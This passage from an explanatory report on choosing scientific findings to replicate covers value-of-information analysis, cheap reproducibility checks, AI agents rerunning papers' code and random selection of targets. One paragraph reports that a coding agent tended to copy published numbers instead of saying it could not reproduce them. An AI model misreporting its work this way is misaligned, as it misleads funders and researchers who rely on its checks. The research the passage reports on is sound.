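Researchers whose papers were used in these tests had no reason to write them to score well with a predictor, because nobody was using one to judge them. That could change. Adam Russell, who conceived SCORE at DARPA, imagined something like a credit score for science, according to The New York Times. If such a score decided which papers escaped checking, researchers would try to raise their papers' scores.

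Authors could easily manipulate the p-value. If a hypothesis is false, a single analysis has a 0.5% chance of producing a p-value of .005 or less. An author who tries ten independent analyses and reports the lowest p-value has about a 5% chance. Real analyses of the same data overlap, so the increase would be smaller. If many authors did this, a p-value of .005 would be weaker evidence that a finding will replicate, and forecasts based on older papers would be too optimistic.

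Models that use other features have similar weaknesses. The agents in Chakravorti and colleagues' markets used 41 features, including details about the authors, the journal and the funding. A paper with a well-known co-author might score higher than an equally reliable one by a newcomer. Authors could also reword their papers to raise their scores, as they could with forecasts of influence.

Some attempts to raise a score would also improve the research. If a predictor gives higher scores to studies with large samples, and authors respond by recruiting more participants, their findings will be more reliable. A funder should therefore favour features that are hard to improve without improving the study. It should also replicate some high-scoring papers, chosen at random, to check whether the scores still predict which findings replicate.

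## Calculating what a replication is worth to a decision

A replication of a medical finding can be worth millions to a health service or nothing, depending on what the service would do without it. Health economists calculate such values with value-of-information analysis, which they use to judge whether clinical trials are worth funding. The value of information is how much a decision is expected to improve if the decision-maker learns something before making it. The method works best when a known person or organisation is about to make a known decision. Much basic research leads to no such decision, so its funders usually have to use rougher measures.

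Suppose a health service is deciding whether to adopt a new treatment for 10,000 patients based on one published study. Adopting the treatment will bring benefits worth $10 million if the finding is true, but lose the service $8 million if the finding is false. Rejecting the treatment brings no gain or loss. The service thinks there is a 60% chance that the finding is true.

### What certainty would be worth

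If the service had to choose today, adopting the treatment would have an expected gain of 0.6 × $10 million − 0.4 × $8 million = $2.8 million. That is better than zero, so the service should adopt it, despite a 40% chance that this is a mistake.

If the service could first learn for certain whether the finding was true, it would adopt the treatment only when it worked. Its expected gain would be 0.6 × 10 = $6 million. The difference of $3.2 million is the **expected value of perfect information (EVPI)**:

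**EVPI = expected gain if we choose after learning the truth − expected gain if we choose now**

No study of the finding can be worth more to the decision than the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues (2020) therefore advise analysts to compare the EVPI with the cost of research first, and to stop if the research would cost more. They give this advice in *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions*, written for a task force of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics.

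Most real decisions involve more than two options and many uncertain quantities, so analysts simulate the possibilities thousands of times. Fenwick and colleagues illustrate this with five simulations of three treatments. Treatment Y has the best average, at 13 units of health per patient (a unit is worth one year of life in full health), but it is best in only two of the five. Choosing the best treatment in every simulation would give an average of 15 units, so perfect information is worth 2 units per patient. For 100 patients a year over five years, that comes to 943 units after discounting future benefits. At $50,000 a unit, the EVPI is $47 million.

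### What one replication would be worth

A replication can give the wrong answer, so it is worth less than knowing for certain whether the finding is true. Suppose a replication of the treatment study would have a 90% chance of succeeding if the finding is true and a 5% chance if it is false.

| Result | Finding true | Finding false | Total | Chance that the finding is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
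| Success | 54% | 2% | 56% | 96% |
| Failure | 6% | 38% | 44% | 14% |

After a success, the service should adopt the treatment. After a failure, adopting it would have an expected loss of about $5.5 million, so the service should reject it. If the service follows this rule, its expected gain is 0.54 × 10 − 0.02 × 8 = $5.24 million. Subtracting the $2.8 million it could expect without the replication leaves $2.44 million, the **expected value of sample information (EVSI)**:

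**EVSI = expected gain if we choose after seeing the study − expected gain if we choose now**

Counting the decisions that the replication changes gives the same figure. The replication has a 38% chance of saving the service from an $8 million loss, which is worth $3.04 million on average. It also has a 6% chance of leading the service to reject a treatment that works, which costs $0.6 million on average.

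Now suppose the service starts out 95% sure. A failed replication would lower the probability to 67%, and adopting the treatment would still have an expected gain of $4 million. The service would adopt it whatever the result, so the replication is worth nothing. Perfect information would still be worth $0.4 million, because certainty could change the decision. Two independent replications would together be worth about $270,000, because two failures would lower the probability to 17%, which is enough to change the decision.

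In this example, the service should adopt the treatment if the finding is more than 44% (8 / 18) likely to be true. A replication has value only when its result changes that decision, which requires a failure if the prior is above 44% and a success if it is below. With a prior of 30%, the service would reject the treatment unless a replication succeeded, and the replication would be worth $2.42 million, almost the same as with a prior of 60%. Dworkin's model would not count this benefit because it leaves out the value of confirming a finding.

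These figures assume that the replication does not repeat a flaw in the original study. If a shared flaw gave a false finding a 50% chance of replicating, the replication would be worth only $1 million.

### Subtracting the cost of the study

To decide whether a study is worth running, and how large it should be, analysts calculate its **expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS)**:

**ENBS = (value of the study per person × number of people affected) − cost of the study**

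The replication with 90% power is worth $244 per patient, or $2.44 million for the 10,000 patients. If it costs $500,000, its net benefit is $1.94 million.

The table compares replications of different sizes. It assumes that each participant costs $500, that 1,000 participants give 90% power, and that the false-positive rate is always 5%.

| Power | Participants | Value | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
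| 50% | 320 | $0.04m | $0.16m | −$0.12m |
| 80% | 720 | $1.84m | $0.36m | $1.48m |
| 90% | 1,000 | $2.44m | $0.50m | $1.94m |
| 95% | 1,260 | $2.74m | $0.63m | $2.11m |
| 99% | 1,840 | $2.98m | $0.92m | $2.06m |

The smallest replication is the cheapest, but it is a waste of money because a failure at 50% power is such weak evidence that the service would be almost indifferent between adopting and rejecting the treatment. A team can run such a study by accident. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* points out that replicators who choose a sample size to detect the original estimate will, on average, have less power than they planned.

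Delay also reduces a replication's value. If the 10,000 patients arrive evenly over five years and the replication takes one year, the result can help only 8,000 of them, so its value falls from $2.44 million to $1.95 million. If the service also withholds the treatment during that year, the first 2,000 patients lose an expected $0.56 million in benefits. Waiting can still be the better choice if adoption requires equipment or buildings that the service could not resell. Fenwick and colleagues note that in such cases a health service can limit payment for the treatment to patients who take part in the research.

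The number of people affected should include only those whose treatment would change. Standard value-of-information analysis assumes that every doctor follows the best available evidence, which Fenwick and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. If only a third of doctors responded to the replication, it would be worth about $0.8 million instead of $2.44 million.

A British analysis, *The cost-effectiveness of penicillin allergy assessment pathway (PAAP)* (2025), applied the method to a proposal to collect more data. An earlier trial of testing whether patients' recorded penicillin allergies were real had fallen 1,267 people short of its recruitment target. Recruiting them would cost £2.37 million and take 46 months. This follow-on trial would be worth £249 per patient if it measured only clinical outcomes, and £3,097 if it also measured costs and quality of life. For about 80,000 eligible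 patients over ten years, the net benefits of the two versions would be £17.2 million and £241.5 million.

The most efficient design had 840 participants and a net benefit of £241.7 million, hardly more than the full-sized trial's. The choice of what to measure therefore mattered far more than the exact sample size. Analysts can find the most valuable measurements by calculating the value of perfect information about one uncertain quantity at a time. The most uncertain quantity is not always the most valuable to study, because learning it may not change the decision.

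### How health funders have used these estimates

Minelli and Baio (2015) argue in *Value of Information* that funders mostly set research priorities by consensus among experts and other interested groups, which makes the process opaque and open to lobbying. Trials of value-of-information analysis in Britain and the United States have produced clear rankings, but these have had little effect on what funders choose.

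Claxton, Eggington and colleagues (2005) reanalysed six treatment and screening decisions in *A Pilot Study of Value of Information Analysis to Support Research Recommendations* for NICE, which advises the health service in England and Wales on which treatments to use. The value of perfect information ranged from £2.8 million for a new method of cervical screening to £865 million for clopidogrel, a drug that prevents blood clots, in stroke patients. The estimates suggested that some of the research NICE had recommended was not a priority.

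In the United States, the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI) paid for a test of using value estimates in trial review at SWOG, a network of cancer researchers. Carlson, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review*, estimated the value of nine proposed trials. SWOG's executive committee scored each proposal from 1 (best) to 5, then scored it again after seeing the estimate. The table shows six of the nine.

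| Proposed trial | Estimated value | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer of unknown origin | $16.4 billion | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Bladder cancer | $2.4 billion | 2.75 | 2.50 |
| Breast cancer | $2.4 billion | 2.75 | 2.88 |
| Pancreatic cancer | $0.73 billion | 2.50 | 2.83 |
| Colorectal cancer (86 patients) | −$1.1 billion | 2.22 | 2.50 |
| Colorectal cancer (102 patients) | −$2.1 billion | 3.00 | 4.00 |

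Scores changed for eight of the nine proposals, but the committee did not reverse any decision to approve or reject a trial. The proposal with by far the highest estimated value had the worst score, and the estimate did not improve that score. The committee's favourite had a negative estimated value. We can't tell from the study whether the committee or the estimates were the better guide.

Some of these trials had a negative estimated value because they tested very expensive drugs, even though information should never have a negative value to someone who can ignore it. If a trial succeeded and doctors started using the drug, the extra cost could exceed the health benefit, which the analysts valued at $150,000 per year of healthy life. Investigators complained that this punished them for prices they did not control, so the analysts added an estimate that left out costs. When others objected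 that trials for rare cancers would always score badly, the analysts also showed the value per patient.

At the end, 42% of the committee members who answered a survey supported adding the estimates to the review process, 41% were neutral and 17% were opposed. Carlson and colleagues also report that committees in the British pilots found the results interesting but did not change their decisions. *Practical metrics for establishing the health benefits of research* (2020) says that funders do not routinely use this kind of evidence. But *Developing the research roadmap together* (2026) describes how researchers planning studies of childhood cancer surgery used value-of-information analysis to help set priorities, alongside reviews of the evidence and the views of patients and families.

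### Deciding whether to repeat a study

A recent use of value of information comes close to choosing which studies to replicate. Researchers who run clinical trials often test ways of recruiting participants or keeping them in the trial, and must then decide whether to test the same method again. Existing guidance listed five criteria for this decision, but the evidence was so sparse that applying them would rarely lead anyone to stop testing. In *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2*, Gkekas, Parker and colleagues (2026) added value of information as a sixth criterion and applied it to 53 recruitment methods and 51 retention methods.

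For each method, they simulated effects within the 95% confidence interval from earlier studies. For telephone reminders, the interval ran from a 1.25-fold to a 3.02-fold increase in recruitment. Every value in that range favours reminders, so more research had an estimated value of zero. For improved information leaflets, the interval ran from 0.85 to 1.09 times the usual retention. The leaflets seemed more likely to reduce retention than to improve it, but they improved it in a third of the simulations. Resolving that doubt would retain about 11 more people per 1,000. The team recommends more research when this figure is above the median for similar methods, which is 3.72 per 1,000 for retention.

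This calculation is quick and can be done in a spreadsheet, but it has a serious weakness as a way to choose replications. If a result is statistically significant, its confidence interval leaves out "no effect", so the simulations never include the possibility that the method doesn't work. Further research on a significant result then always has a value of zero, no matter how doubtful the result is, even if the evidence comes from only two studies, as it did for telephone reminders. A funder should instead use a prior that allows for significant findings being false, as many are.

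The median is also an odd cut-off. About half of the methods will be above it even if the evidence for all of them becomes very strong, and it doesn't depend on what another study would cost.

### When nobody has a decision to make

The treatment example depends on knowing what the health service will do with the result. A study of how infants learn words may have no comparable user who will base a decision on it. Even in research meant to guide medical practice, the people involved had to be clear about the decision from an early stage, Claxton, Ginnelly and colleagues (2004) concluded in *A pilot study on the use of decision theory*, which was carried out for the British health service's research programme.

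Hardwicke, Tessler and colleagues (2018) proposed a version for science in general in *A Bayesian decision-making framework for replication*. They argued that not every study needs replicating, and that researchers can choose among studies by treating their beliefs as probabilities and updating them as evidence comes in. Lakens (2018) welcomed their commentary as an independent replication of his own group's idea that decision theory should determine which replications are worth doing.

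A Bayesian can value a study by how much it is likely to change beliefs, even if nobody will act on it. Hardwicke and colleagues cite early work on this approach by the physicist David MacKay. A common measure is the expected information gain:

**expected information gain = uncertainty before the study − expected uncertainty after it**

Uncertainty is usually measured in bits. If *p* is the probability that a finding is true, the uncertainty is −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p), which equals 1 bit at even odds and 0 at certainty. In the treatment example, the uncertainty with a prior of 60% is 0.97 bits, and the replication would remove 0.59 bits on average. With a prior of 95%, the uncertainty is 0.29 bits, and the replication would remove 0.13 bits on average.

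So we still learn something from the replication in the second case, although it is worth nothing to the health service. That makes information gain a reasonable measure for basic research, where knowledge may later prove useful in unforeseen ways. But a funder has to weight information gain by the claim's importance, as Isager and colleagues do with their simpler measure of uncertainty.

When the aim is to measure a quantity rather than test a claim, a funder can instead value a study by how much more precise it would make the estimate. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (2021) explains how to do this with the same methods.

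Some basic research does affect a decision, because other laboratories are deciding whether to build on it. Suppose a follow-up project would gain a net $300,000 if the original finding is true and lose $300,000 if it is false. With the same 60% prior and the same replication as before, learning the result first is worth $96,000 to one laboratory. If ten laboratories are about to start such projects and would wait for the result, it is worth $960,000 in total. Dworkin's model makes a similar calculation, using citations as a substitute for asking the laboratories.

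The calculation is unreliable when the main benefit depends on several further discoveries. A finding in cell biology might one day contribute to a treatment worth $1 billion. Its expected contribution is $10 million if the chance of that is 1 in 100, but only $100,000 if the chance is 1 in 10,000. Nobody can reliably tell these chances apart, so a precise-looking value for replicating the finding would mostly reflect a guess.

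Even in medicine, analysts have to guess how long a result will remain useful. Fenwick and colleagues found that published studies tend to use one year and then 10 to 20 years without clear justification, although the choice can greatly change the calculated value. They also warn that no model can include possibilities that nobody has thought of.

### When people disagree about the prior

The specialists at SWOG had trouble saying how uncertain they were about the treatments they wanted to test. Carlson and colleagues surveyed the whole disease committee, not just the team proposing the trial, which might be too optimistic. They also gave the experts figures from past trials, and sometimes used historical success rates instead of opinions.

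Disagreement matters less if we look at the whole range of priors. For the treatment example, the values are:

| Prior probability | Best choice now | Value of perfect information | Value of the replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Reject | $0.50m | $0.07m |
| 20% | Reject | $2.00m | $1.48m |
| 44% | Either | $4.44m | $3.78m |
| 60% | Adopt | $3.20m | $2.44m |
| 80% | Adopt | $1.60m | $0.72m |
| 95% | Adopt | $0.40m | $0 |

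If the replication costs $500,000, it is worth funding for any prior between about 10% and 83%. A sceptic with a prior of 20% and an enthusiast with a prior of 80% would disagree about the treatment but could agree to fund the replication. A funder can therefore start by finding the range of priors that would justify the cost, and ask experts for more precise estimates only if their priors fall near either end of that range.

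The prior that matters most is that of whoever will make the decision. If a funder thinks there is a 60% chance that a treatment works but doctors are 95% sure it does, the doctors will keep using it after a single failed replication. The funder should then either pay for stronger evidence or spend the money elsewhere. It should also ask the doctors in advance what result would change their minds, since people who say they would follow the evidence may find reasons not to once they see it.

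### When a simple score is enough

In the 2004 British pilot, Claxton and colleagues estimated that a full analysis needed about six weeks of researcher time per topic, spread over 10 to 12 weeks. At that rate, 1,000 candidates would take one researcher more than a century. PCORI's *Value of Information and Research Prioritization* says the time needed to build models makes it hard to rank large numbers of topics.

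Simple models and ready-made code can reduce the work. For the SWOG trials, Carlson and colleagues used a model in which patients moved between at most three states, such as alive before the cancer progressed, alive afterwards, and dead. The analysis was fast enough to fit between a proposal's final statistical review and the committee's meeting. Vervaart's *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* provides a general algorithm and code for trials that measure how long patients survive. But software cannot do the hardest parts of the analysis. In their NICE pilot, Claxton and colleagues concluded that these were defining the decision, combining the evidence and describing the uncertainty. Leaving out one plausible treatment could greatly change the value of further research.

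A score such as RVCn is good enough for a first pass through thousands of papers, and may be good enough for the final choice if the replications are cheap. Spending six weeks of a researcher's time deciding whether to run a $10,000 online survey makes little sense when the survey would test the finding directly.

The two-outcome calculation in the treatment example takes a few minutes once someone has estimated the gain, the loss, the prior and the study's power. A funder could use it for every shortlisted finding that has an identifiable user, and vary the inputs to see whether the answer changes. If the replication is worth its cost under all plausible inputs, or under none, more modelling will add little. A full analysis is most useful for an expensive replication when the answer is still in doubt and a health agency or company has said it will act on the result.

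## Ordering checks from code reruns to independent replication

A funder with a shortlist can start by checking the data and code that come with many papers, which costs far less than collecting new data. These checks sometimes reveal a mistake so serious that there is no point in replicating the finding. But passing them is only weak evidence that a finding will replicate, so they are better for removing broken findings than for picking out reliable ones.

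### Five checks, from cheapest to most expensive

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic consistency check | Missing files, code that runs only on the author's computer, numbers that disagree within the paper | Mistakes made consistently throughout | Minutes of computer time |
| Rerunning the code | Printed results that the code does not produce | Mistakes in the code itself or in preparing the data | Minutes for software, hours for a person |
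| Rebuilding the analysis from raw data | Errors in cleaning data, excluding participants or merging files | Poor choices that the paper describes accurately | Hours or days of skilled work |
| Robustness check | Conclusions that depend on one choice of analysis | An unlucky sample or a flawed design | Hours or days of skilled work |
| Replication by an independent team | Results that were due to chance | Flaws that the new study copies | Thousands of dollars to $75,000 or more |

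Software can do the first check and often the second. The 20% Statistician's *Automatic computational reproducibility checks with Metacheck* (2026) demonstrates a program that looks for common mistakes in shared files, runs the code and compares the output with the paper, all without AI. A stranger's code could delete files or send them elsewhere, so it is safer to run it isolated from the internet and from one's own files.

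Rebuilding from raw data takes longer, but researchers make many of the choices that affect a result before the final dataset exists. In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, 146 teams estimated the same causal effect and got substantially different answers. Giving every team the same research design reduced agreement, partly because some teams failed to follow it. Agreement improved when the organisers also restricted how teams cleaned and prepared the data. A robustness check that starts from the final dataset cannot reveal variation caused by cleaning and preparation.

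Even a replication does not always give a clear answer. Villaseñor Agúndez and Nax (2026) point out in *A meta-perspective on reproducibility and replication rates* that between 28.6% and 74.8% of the results tested in SCORE replicated, depending on the definition of success.

### When a cheap check pays for itself

A cheap check saves money if it stops enough findings from reaching the next, more expensive one:

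**a check pays if its cost < share of findings it stops × cost of the next check**

The rule works only if failing the check would convince the funder that a replication is unnecessary, as when correcting a coding error makes the effect disappear. Otherwise, the check doesn't spare the funder a replication.

Suppose a funder has 100 findings and could replicate each for $10,000. The prices and the numbers stopped are invented for illustration.

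| Check | Findings checked | Price each | Total cost | Findings stopped | Replication cost avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency check | 100 | $5 | $500 | 1 | $10,000 |
| Code rerun | 99 | $50 | $4,950 | 2 | $20,000 |
| Rebuild from raw data | 97 | $500 | $48,500 | 3 | $30,000 |
| Robustness check | 94 | $1,000 | $94,000 | 6 | $60,000 |
| Replication | 88 | $10,000 | $880,000 | | |

The whole sequence costs $1,027,950, which is more than the $1 million needed to replicate all 100 findings straight away. The first two checks save money, but the next two cost more than they save. Rebuilding, for example, stops 3 of 97 findings, so it saves at most 0.031 × $10,000 = $310 per finding but costs $500. A funder that ran only the first two checks and then replicated the remaining 97 findings would spend $975,450.

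If each replication cost $75,000, as in Dworkin's model, rebuilding and robustness checks would both easily be worth their cost. They would also be worth doing before a $10,000 replication if AI agents could do them well for $50 each.

The numbers of findings stopped are probably too high. They add up to 12 in 100, but only about 3.5% of the reports behind Dworkin's estimate fully overturned the original conclusions. The first two checks are still a safe choice because together they cost less than one replication.

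The rule counts only the money saved on later checks. Correcting an error in an influential paper is also valuable in itself, and a rerun can show a replication team exactly which analysis to repeat.

### Missing files are not errors

In a recent project with the journal *Psychological Science*, the Institute for Replication tested how much reproducibility depends on where the checker starts. Sixty-seven teams checked 64 articles from 2024 and 2025. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports the results.

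| | Starting from the final dataset | Starting from the raw data |
|---|---|---|
| Fully reproducible | 58.2% | 28.4% |
| Partially reproducible | 32.8% | 34.3% |
| Not reproducible | 9.0% | 37.3% |

Much of the difference probably comes from missing material. The final dataset was fully available for 74.6% of the articles, but the raw data for only 46.3%. Documentation seemed to matter too. Of the packages with clear instructions, 87.5% were fully reproducible from the final dataset, compared with about half of the others. However, authors who write clear instructions may also write better code.

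The teams found at least one coding or reporting problem in about 63% of the articles. About a quarter of all the articles had a problem that could affect the results or their interpretation. The teams also compared articles with their preregistrations, the plans that authors file before a study, and found departures that rerunning the code would not have revealed. Of 50 preregistered articles, 42 departed from the plan, and 17 of those disclosed none of the changes.

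*Scaling Reproducibility* (Xu and Yang, 2026) distinguished missing files from errors in a larger sample. Its AI-run system tried to reproduce every regression table in 384 papers from three leading political science journals. It did not fully reproduce 147 papers, but 109 of these had no files available and 24 relied on restricted data. All but 14 of the 251 papers with usable data and code were fully reproducible.

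Counting all 147 as failures would greatly overstate the rerun's value under the cost rule. The rerun would seem to stop 38% of findings and so be worth up to $3,800 per finding before a $10,000 replication. At most 14 papers, or 3.6%, failed for some other reason, so the rerun was worth no more than about $365 per finding. It was worth less if any of those 14 failures weren't decisive, and 11 of the papers were at least partly reproducible.

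A funder should therefore record three possible results: the finding passed, the check found an error, or nobody could complete the check. In the last case, someone should ask the authors for the missing files, and the finding should remain a candidate for replication. Miske and colleagues counted seven papers with inadequate data or code as failures. That is reasonable for measuring how often a reader can reproduce published results, but inadequate data or code is a poor reason to drop a finding.

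### Using AI agents to run the checks

Checking papers by hand takes a lot of labour. *PaperRepro* (2026) notes that one effort to reproduce 110 social science papers involved 347 researchers. Xu and Yang's system took a median of less than 10 minutes per paper when the papers had usable files.

AI was much worse at this two years ago. In a 2024 randomised trial, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*) gave teams of three researchers up to seven hours to check a paper. Teams without AI reproduced the results 94% of the time, compared with 91% for teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant and 37% for teams that let ChatGPT lead. The teams without AI also found more major coding errors than those with an AI assistant.

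Newer agents can rerun most code without help. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Code on 221 tasks from 54 papers. The agent completed 93.4% of the tasks correctly, and every task for 78% of the papers. Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and the agent correctly identified all ten as impossible. When it could read the paper, it identified only 63.3% of them, because it tended to copy the published number instead of reporting that it could not reproduce it. A funder should therefore hide the published results from the agent until it has produced its own.

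*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could rebuild an analysis from the data and a description of the methods, without the original code or results. For the best three agents, the rebuilt estimate had the same direction as the original about 85% to 91% of the time. Most errors arose because the papers had not fully described their methods.

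People had already reproduced all 48 papers in that test, so it was easier than checking papers that no one has tried to reproduce. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), language models reanalysed a set of studies and came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect for only 24% of them, and within 0.20 for 50%. When an agent's answer differs from the published one, the cause may be a mistake by the agent, a vague paper or a real error in the published result, so the difference alone should not stop a finding from moving on to the next check.

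Agents can also read papers and code to look for mistakes. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, measured how often models detected a known error in an economics paper. The best model in July 2026 found 99% of these errors, up from about 30% some 18 months earlier. The lowest cost of finding half of the errors also fell about 90-fold in a year. But models missed more errors when a paper contained several, and their confidence scores were too unreliable to identify papers that needed no human review.

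The harder problem now is deciding which of the reported problems matter. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran a language model on the files for 4,452 economics articles and reported discrepancies in 3,460 of them (*An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*). In an exercise by *The Economist* and the firm Refine, AI models and a human reviewer raised 4,158 issues in 100 papers from top economics journals, but only one paper in ten had a grave error (quoted in Cowen 2026, *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*).

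These reports can be mostly accurate. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, by Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, machine-learning researchers examined 120 problems that an AI auditor had reported in conference papers. They judged only 1.7% to be incorrect and 10% to be either incorrect or trivial. But a real discrepancy can leave the main conclusion unchanged, so someone has to judge its importance, and the budget for an AI check should include that person's time.

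Automated robustness checks have the same difficulty. Schwartz and colleagues found that in 963 of 1,908 articles, removing a single unit from the data changed at least one reported estimate by more than 100%. Some of those estimates may not have mattered to the papers' conclusions. When the main result is this fragile, replication often becomes more useful because the finding is more uncertain. A robustness check should rule out replicating a finding only when the conclusion depends on a choice that nobody can defend.

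### Whether passing a cheap check predicts replication

If findings that passed cheap checks usually replicated, a funder could skip most replications. The main test of this is SCORE, whose teams applied several kinds of check to claims from the same sample of papers. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* found pairwise correlations of 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23 between the results of reproductions, robustness checks and replications. The correlation between reproductions and robustness checks is probably inaccurate, because the teams chose claims for robustness checks partly based on whether those claims had reproduced.

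Even the highest of these correlations would make passing a reproduction a weak guide to whether a finding replicates. Suppose that 72% of findings pass a reproduction and 50% replicate, roughly SCORE's rates. With a correlation of 0.30, about 59% of the findings that passed would replicate, compared with 26% of those that failed. With a correlation of −0.04, the rates would be 49% and 53%, so the funder would learn almost nothing from a pass.

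A weak link makes sense. All 45 false positives in the earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses could have perfect data and code.

Comparing whole fields gives a similar picture. In SCORE, education had the highest estimated replication rate (63%) and the lowest reproduction rate (25%). Economics had the lowest replication rate (43%) and nearly the highest reproduction rate (70%). The samples were small and the uncertainty ranges for the two replication rates overlap widely, so education may not be more replicable than economics. Still, the high reproduction rate in economics would not have given a funder a good reason to replicate fewer economics findings. The Center for Open Science concluded that broadly applicable shortcuts to establishing whether research is reliable are unlikely to exist.

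Passing a code rerun should therefore barely change a finding's priority for replication. A famous result from a small study is still a good target after its code has run perfectly.

In some fields, researchers can test a finding on new data without collecting the data themselves. Schwartz and colleagues describe work by Muravyev, who used a language model to rebuild the main results of 1,328 finance articles and then re-estimated 1,005 of them on data from after the original study period. This can expose a chance result, which rerunning the code cannot do. It works only where someone keeps collecting the same data, and it may repeat any flaw in how that data is measured.

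### Fields that share little data

A funder that made reproduction a condition for replication would exclude nearly all papers in some fields, even though it seems wasteful to replicate a result that nobody can reproduce. Reproduction requires the original data, which Miske and colleagues could get for 54% of papers in political science and public administration and 39% in economics and finance, but for only two of 69 papers in education.

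The shortage of data also makes these fields look less reliable than they may be. Miske and colleagues could at least approximately reproduce 88% of papers when authors supplied both data and code, 73% when they supplied data but no code, and 38% when the team had to reconstruct the dataset from its original sources. Most of the education papers the team tested must have been in this last group, which may explain much of the field's low reproduction rate.

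Excluding papers without data would also reward authors for withholding it, because their findings would never be selected for replication. A funder should instead skip the reproduction stage for these findings and consider them for replication based on their influence, uncertainty and cost. Replication does not require the original data, though it may cost more if the original materials are also missing.

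Journals can do more than funders to close the gap. Xu and Yang estimate that the share of fully reproducible political science papers rose from 29.6% to 79.8% after the three journals adopted new rules on sharing data. The first of the three to have outsiders check authors' files before publication had the highest rate, 84.4%. Other changes in the field may have contributed to the rise. Files that someone has tested before publication are also much cheaper for a funder to check later.

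## Choosing targets at random to estimate a replication rate

A funder that ranks findings by influence, doubt and cost will learn about the ones it replicates, but not how reliable the whole field is. To estimate that, it needs to choose findings at random, or at least know each finding's chance of being chosen. Even the largest replication projects have only partly done this, so their replication rates apply to narrower groups of findings than people often assume.

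### How selection distorts the rate

Suppose half of a field's 1,000 findings are shaky, with a 30% chance of replicating, and the other half are solid, with a 70% chance. The true replication rate is then 50%. A funder looking for mistakes can tell the two groups apart and takes 80 of its 100 targets from the shaky half.

| | Shaky | Solid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings in the field | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
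| Targets | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Successful replications | 24 | 14 | 38 |
| Chance of selection | 16% | 4% | |
| Weight (1 / chance of selection) | 6.25 | 25 | |

The funder observes a rate of 38%. Replicating more findings would not help if it kept choosing them in the same way. But it can recover the true rate by giving each result a weight equal to the inverse of its chance of selection:

**weighted replication rate = total weight of the successes / total weight of all the targets**

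In this example, the estimated replication rate is (24 × 6.25 + 14 × 25) / (80 × 6.25 + 20 × 25) = 500 / 1,000, or 50%. Statisticians call this method inverse-probability weighting. *Contextualizing selection bias in Mendelian randomization* (2018), a genetics paper, explains it with the example of a person who had a 20% chance of entering a sample. That person counts five times, once for themselves and four times for similar people who were left out.

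Choosing famous findings also distorts the estimated rate, but the direction is unclear because there is mixed evidence on whether highly cited papers replicate more or less often.

Weighting works only if the funder knows each finding's chance of selection. If a committee picks targets by discussion, nobody knows those chances. Weighting also can't correct for the absence of findings that had no chance of selection, such as those too expensive to repeat.

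The estimate becomes very imprecise when a few targets represent many findings. In the decision market on 41 online experiments, for example, the two findings drawn at random from the middle 17 each had a 2 in 17 chance of selection, so each counts as 8.5 findings. The estimated rate for all 41 would be 34% if neither replicated, 55% if one did and 76% if both did.

### How the large projects chose their targets

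Gordon and colleagues warn that the replication rates from large projects are hard to compare, because the projects differed in which findings they included and in the statistical power of their replications. The table shows how five of these projects chose their findings.

| Project | How it chose studies | Which result it tested | Size | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (2015) | Teams chose from 2008 articles in three journals | Usually from the last experiment | 100 studies | 36% |
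| Experimental economics (2016) | Every laboratory experiment comparing separate groups in two top journals, 2011–2014 | The most central | 18 studies | 61% |
| Social science in *Science* and *Nature* (2018) | Experiments from 2010–2015 | The first significant effect, then the most important | 21 studies | 62% |
| Many Labs 2 (2018) | Organisers chose a varied set of classic and recent findings | Chosen with the study | 28 findings | 50% |
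| SCORE (2026) | Random pool from 62 journals, then whatever teams could do | A positive claim | 164 papers | 49% |

**Psychology.** The Open Science Collaboration, which ran the 2015 project, reported that the three journals published 488 articles in 2008. It made 158 of them available to replication teams, which chose 111 and completed 100 replications. Critics cited in *Proposal of a Selection Protocol for Replication of Studies* (Murphy, Mesquida and colleagues, 2022) objected that the targets were neither representative of psychology nor randomly drawn from the eligible studies. The 36% rate therefore applies to studies from three prominent journals in one year that a team was willing and able to repeat.

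**Experimental economics.** This project replicated every eligible study, so teams could not choose easy or suspicious ones. But 18 studies are a small basis for conclusions about a field. Even if they were a random sample of experimental economics, the margin of error would be about 22 percentage points either way. The sample is not random, because both journals are among the most selective in economics.

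The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology completed only 50 of its 193 planned experiments, from 23 of 53 high-profile papers. Murphy and colleagues note that 92% of its effect estimates were smaller than the originals, whereas about half would have been if the originals were accurate. This is strong evidence that the original results of the repeated experiments were exaggerated, but the experiments that were too hard or expensive to repeat might have replicated better or worse.

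The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, which reported its results in 2025, drew 60 experiments at random from Brazilian papers that used one of three common laboratory methods. It completed valid replication attempts for 47. Between 15% and 45% replicated, depending on the criterion. The random draw makes this a better estimate for those three methods in Brazil than a nonrandom sample would give, but it doesn't cover the rest of biomedicine.

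Murphy and colleagues propose a similar approach for sports science. They would list recent experiments from leading journals that laboratories could repeat, then draw from that list at random. Filtering before the draw limits which studies the rate applies to, but readers can see the limits. If teams drop inconvenient studies after the draw, it is much harder to tell which studies the remaining ones represent.

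### Choosing a result within a paper

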